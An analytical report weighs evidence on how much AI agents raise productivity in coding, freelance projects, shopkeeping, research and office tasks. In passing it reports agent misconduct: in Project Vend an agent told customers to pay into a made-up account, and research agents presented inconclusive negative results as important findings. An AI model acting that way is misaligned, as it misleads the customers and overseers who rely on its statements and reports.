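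Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR considers them unreliable because the developers had come to dislike working without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

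A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose those tasks make up 30% of a developer's work, and AI halves the time they take but saves only 4% on everything else. The true saving is about 18% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 4%), but the trial would measure 4%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis that deliberately favours high values to allow for such selection, arrives at about 20%.

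The remaining tasks had other problems. Some developers didn't finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

METR thinks its figures probably understate the speedup, and that seems right. However, a developer's refusal to work without AI is better evidence that they prefer using it than that it makes them faster, since the first group had also expected to be faster. The first trial may have had the same selection problem. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back important tasks and large new projects, where AI might have helped more.

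### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

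AI fairly clearly raised developers' output, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Not all of the increase can be attributed to AI, because other things at the company changed too. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times at the April 2026 level of use. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. Those averages include the first months of use, when the gain was small. He and colleagues also think the methods attribute some of AI's effect to the changes that affected everyone.

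The engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the doubling target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference fits the mixed experiences of the programmers who replied to Newport, but it may partly reflect the more modern programming languages used in the newer projects.

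By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, which comes to about $19 per pull request. That is little compared with an engineer's salary. The larger cost fell on reviewers, each of whom had about twice as many pull requests to deal with:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
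| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company had therefore met its target partly by letting software do much of the checking. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many quick bug fixes. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures can miss outages like the two that made Newport's correspondent go back to programming by hand, or code that becomes harder to maintain over several years.

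Human review is also limited in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 code repositories related to AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically a somewhat smaller share of those that did. The difference disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so a minority of very active contributors probably accounts for it. Among contributors who work with fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

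### Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rebuild Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript code, on a different technical basis in 11 days. This port is among the most striking individual successes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the agents.

A port suits agents unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do, so an agent can run both and compare the results, and nobody has to decide which features users want. Sumner also knew the program better than anyone, and his employer had a strong reason to supply plenty of computing power. His port is good evidence that agents can do a very large multi-step task when the right answer is easy to check, but weak evidence of how fast an ordinary team could build something new.

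### Why finished products rise much less

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the path from code to product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. For developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, those that work alongside a person and those that work alone, the estimated output was:

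| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four.

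Several people have to work on a program before it reaches a user. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 26. If agents double the team's output to 40, the reviewers still get through only 26, so finished work rises by 30%. The other 14 changes wait, or somebody approves them without reading them properly. Hiring more reviewers would help until the team reached another limit, such as testing or deciding what to build.

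Demirer and colleagues describe this with a standard economic formula. In a simplified version with equal weights, finished output is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where C is the amount of code, H is the human work that follows, and both start at 1. The exponent ρ depends on how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate of this ease, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If code rises to 2.8 times its former level and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code it would rise by just 26%. Their full model applies the same idea at each stage from code to release.

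Some of the extra code may still be useful. The GitHub data omit much of the software that companies write for their own use, and a program can be valuable to one person without being released or downloaded by others. New apps may also need more than three months to find users. But the results are a good reason not to assume that twice as many pull requests means twice as much useful software. METR now asks programmers separately about the speed and the value of their work, although it considers surveys a flawed way to measure either.

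### Freelance projects a client would accept

Freelance work is a stricter test because the finished product has to meet a client's standards. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. They include jewellery designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean cost was $633.

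In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three trained evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered. The agent succeeds if a majority judge that its work meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The paper reports 94% agreement between evaluators, but agreement was easier to reach because nearly all of the early results were failures.

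The best agent at the launch in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The scores have since risen considerably, according to Scale Labs:

| Agent | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | 21.3% | 51 |

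The two leaders are one project apart, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 17% to 27%.

Part of the rise comes from giving the agents a better setup. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the limit in the July tests was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work until it approved the result or the money ran out. A buyer can use the same setup, so the higher scores are real, but they don't measure how much the models alone improved.

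An agent that succeeds 21% of the time could save a client money if the client tried it first and hired a freelancer only when it failed. If the agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, this would save about $134 on a project of average price (21.25% of $633) and about $43 on a $200 project, before subtracting the cost of the agent and of checking its work. At Fable 5's limit of $150, the attempt would lose money in both cases, though many projects cost less than the limit.

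Checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of older models' work as human evaluators did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was unacceptable. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude, but a judge had to open the model to notice. An evaluator with poor computer skills will miss the same problems as the agent that did the work.

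The agents' success rate on these projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, whereas METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. Agents can finish some long coding and digital art projects in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A manager choosing work for an agent therefore has to consider the kind of work as well as its length.

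The index leaves out some work that agents do well, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see, because the evaluators' platform can't display it. It also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the index's projects are clearly defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. It would also be unreasonable to expect a score of 100%, since a second freelancer would probably lose some of these comparisons too.

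### Claude keeps a shop

A shopkeeper's decisions affect one another for weeks, and the accounts show the result. In Project Vend, an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work.

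The agent ran the business badly and lost money, though it could manage most of the individual steps, such as finding suppliers and answering requests. Anthropic reported that it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that sold online for $15. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

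In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent got better records of what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the fixed procedures. A second agent, appointed chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

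The improvement didn't last when customers were less friendly. When The Wall Street Journal let a version of the agent run a vending machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away goods, including a games console, and it lost hundreds of dollars. An agent that handles money has to cope with people who want to mislead it, although office staff testing an AI for fun are unusual customers, and a normal shop can set its till to block giveaways. These agents also had trouble when everyone meant well.

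### Research that its experts rejected

AI companies expect agents to take over a growing share of their research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions judged the results.

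Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, full web access, additional computing for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including writing the code and running the experiments. They also proposed ideas close to those of the original authors. But the authors rated the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

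The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented inconclusive negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They left more than half of the model budget unspent, although they could see how much remained.

More checking alone wouldn't have fixed the papers, because they needed better experiments and the agents didn't come up with any. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

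Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the model or scaffold is unlikely to explain the result. The test was also very demanding. A researcher who was willing to choose the experiments and only wanted an assistant to run them might have been quite happy with the agents' work.

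### Full and partial credit in office work

The verdict on an agent can also depend on how testers count unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, describes a test of 108 everyday and professional computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must follow a guide, gather receipts from emails and bank records, notice a new message that changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

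Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks on the new test, the best result in the study. It had scored 83.5% on an improved edition of the original OSWorld, whose median task takes a person about two minutes. None of the models compared by task length completed any task that takes a person longer than about 163 minutes. The agents could mostly operate the programs, but they forgot conditions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked and failed to check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. Such errors are easy to miss because an expense form with the wrong amount looks much like a correct one.

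The runs were also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task counting failures. GPT-5.5 cost less, at about $26 per task or $196 per completed task, but it completed only 13.0% of the tasks. A person paid $60 an hour, the rate the Stanford study assumed for a penetration tester, would do the median task for $96.

The same run of Opus 4.8 also scored 54.8% under partial credit. The test divides each task into checkpoints, 27 on average, and gives credit for each one the agent gets right. An agent that got 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints right on an expense claim would earn 96% under partial credit and nothing under full completion, whether its mistake was a badly named file or the wrong amount of money.

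In September 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the leading model for using computers, with a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score gives partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6%. The most comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, which makes the improvement about 18 points.

Even two partial scores may not be comparable, because researchers use the test in different ways, with different budgets and scaffolds. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses a later release of the test and covers only the 82 tasks that don't need the internet. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can run text commands directly, while most of the official comparison agents work mainly through the screen.

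A partial score alone doesn't determine the share of tasks a model completed. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). A model with a partial score of 72.6% completed at most 72.6% of the tasks and could in principle have completed none.

We can roughly estimate Astra's completion rate by assuming an average credit for its unfinished tasks. If b is the share of tasks completed and u is the average credit on the rest, the partial score is b + (1 − b)u. For Opus 4.8, u was about 43%. If it was the same for Astra, Astra completed about 52% of the tasks. If Astra's unfinished tasks averaged 60%, it completed about 32%, and if they averaged 30%, it completed about 61%. All three estimates are well above Opus 4.8's 20.6%, so Astra probably finished more tasks, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

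Partial credit is the more useful score for an employee who plans to finish the agent's work. It doesn't measure the time saved, though, because the employee still has to find the mistakes. If the agent submits the claim by itself, only full completion counts.
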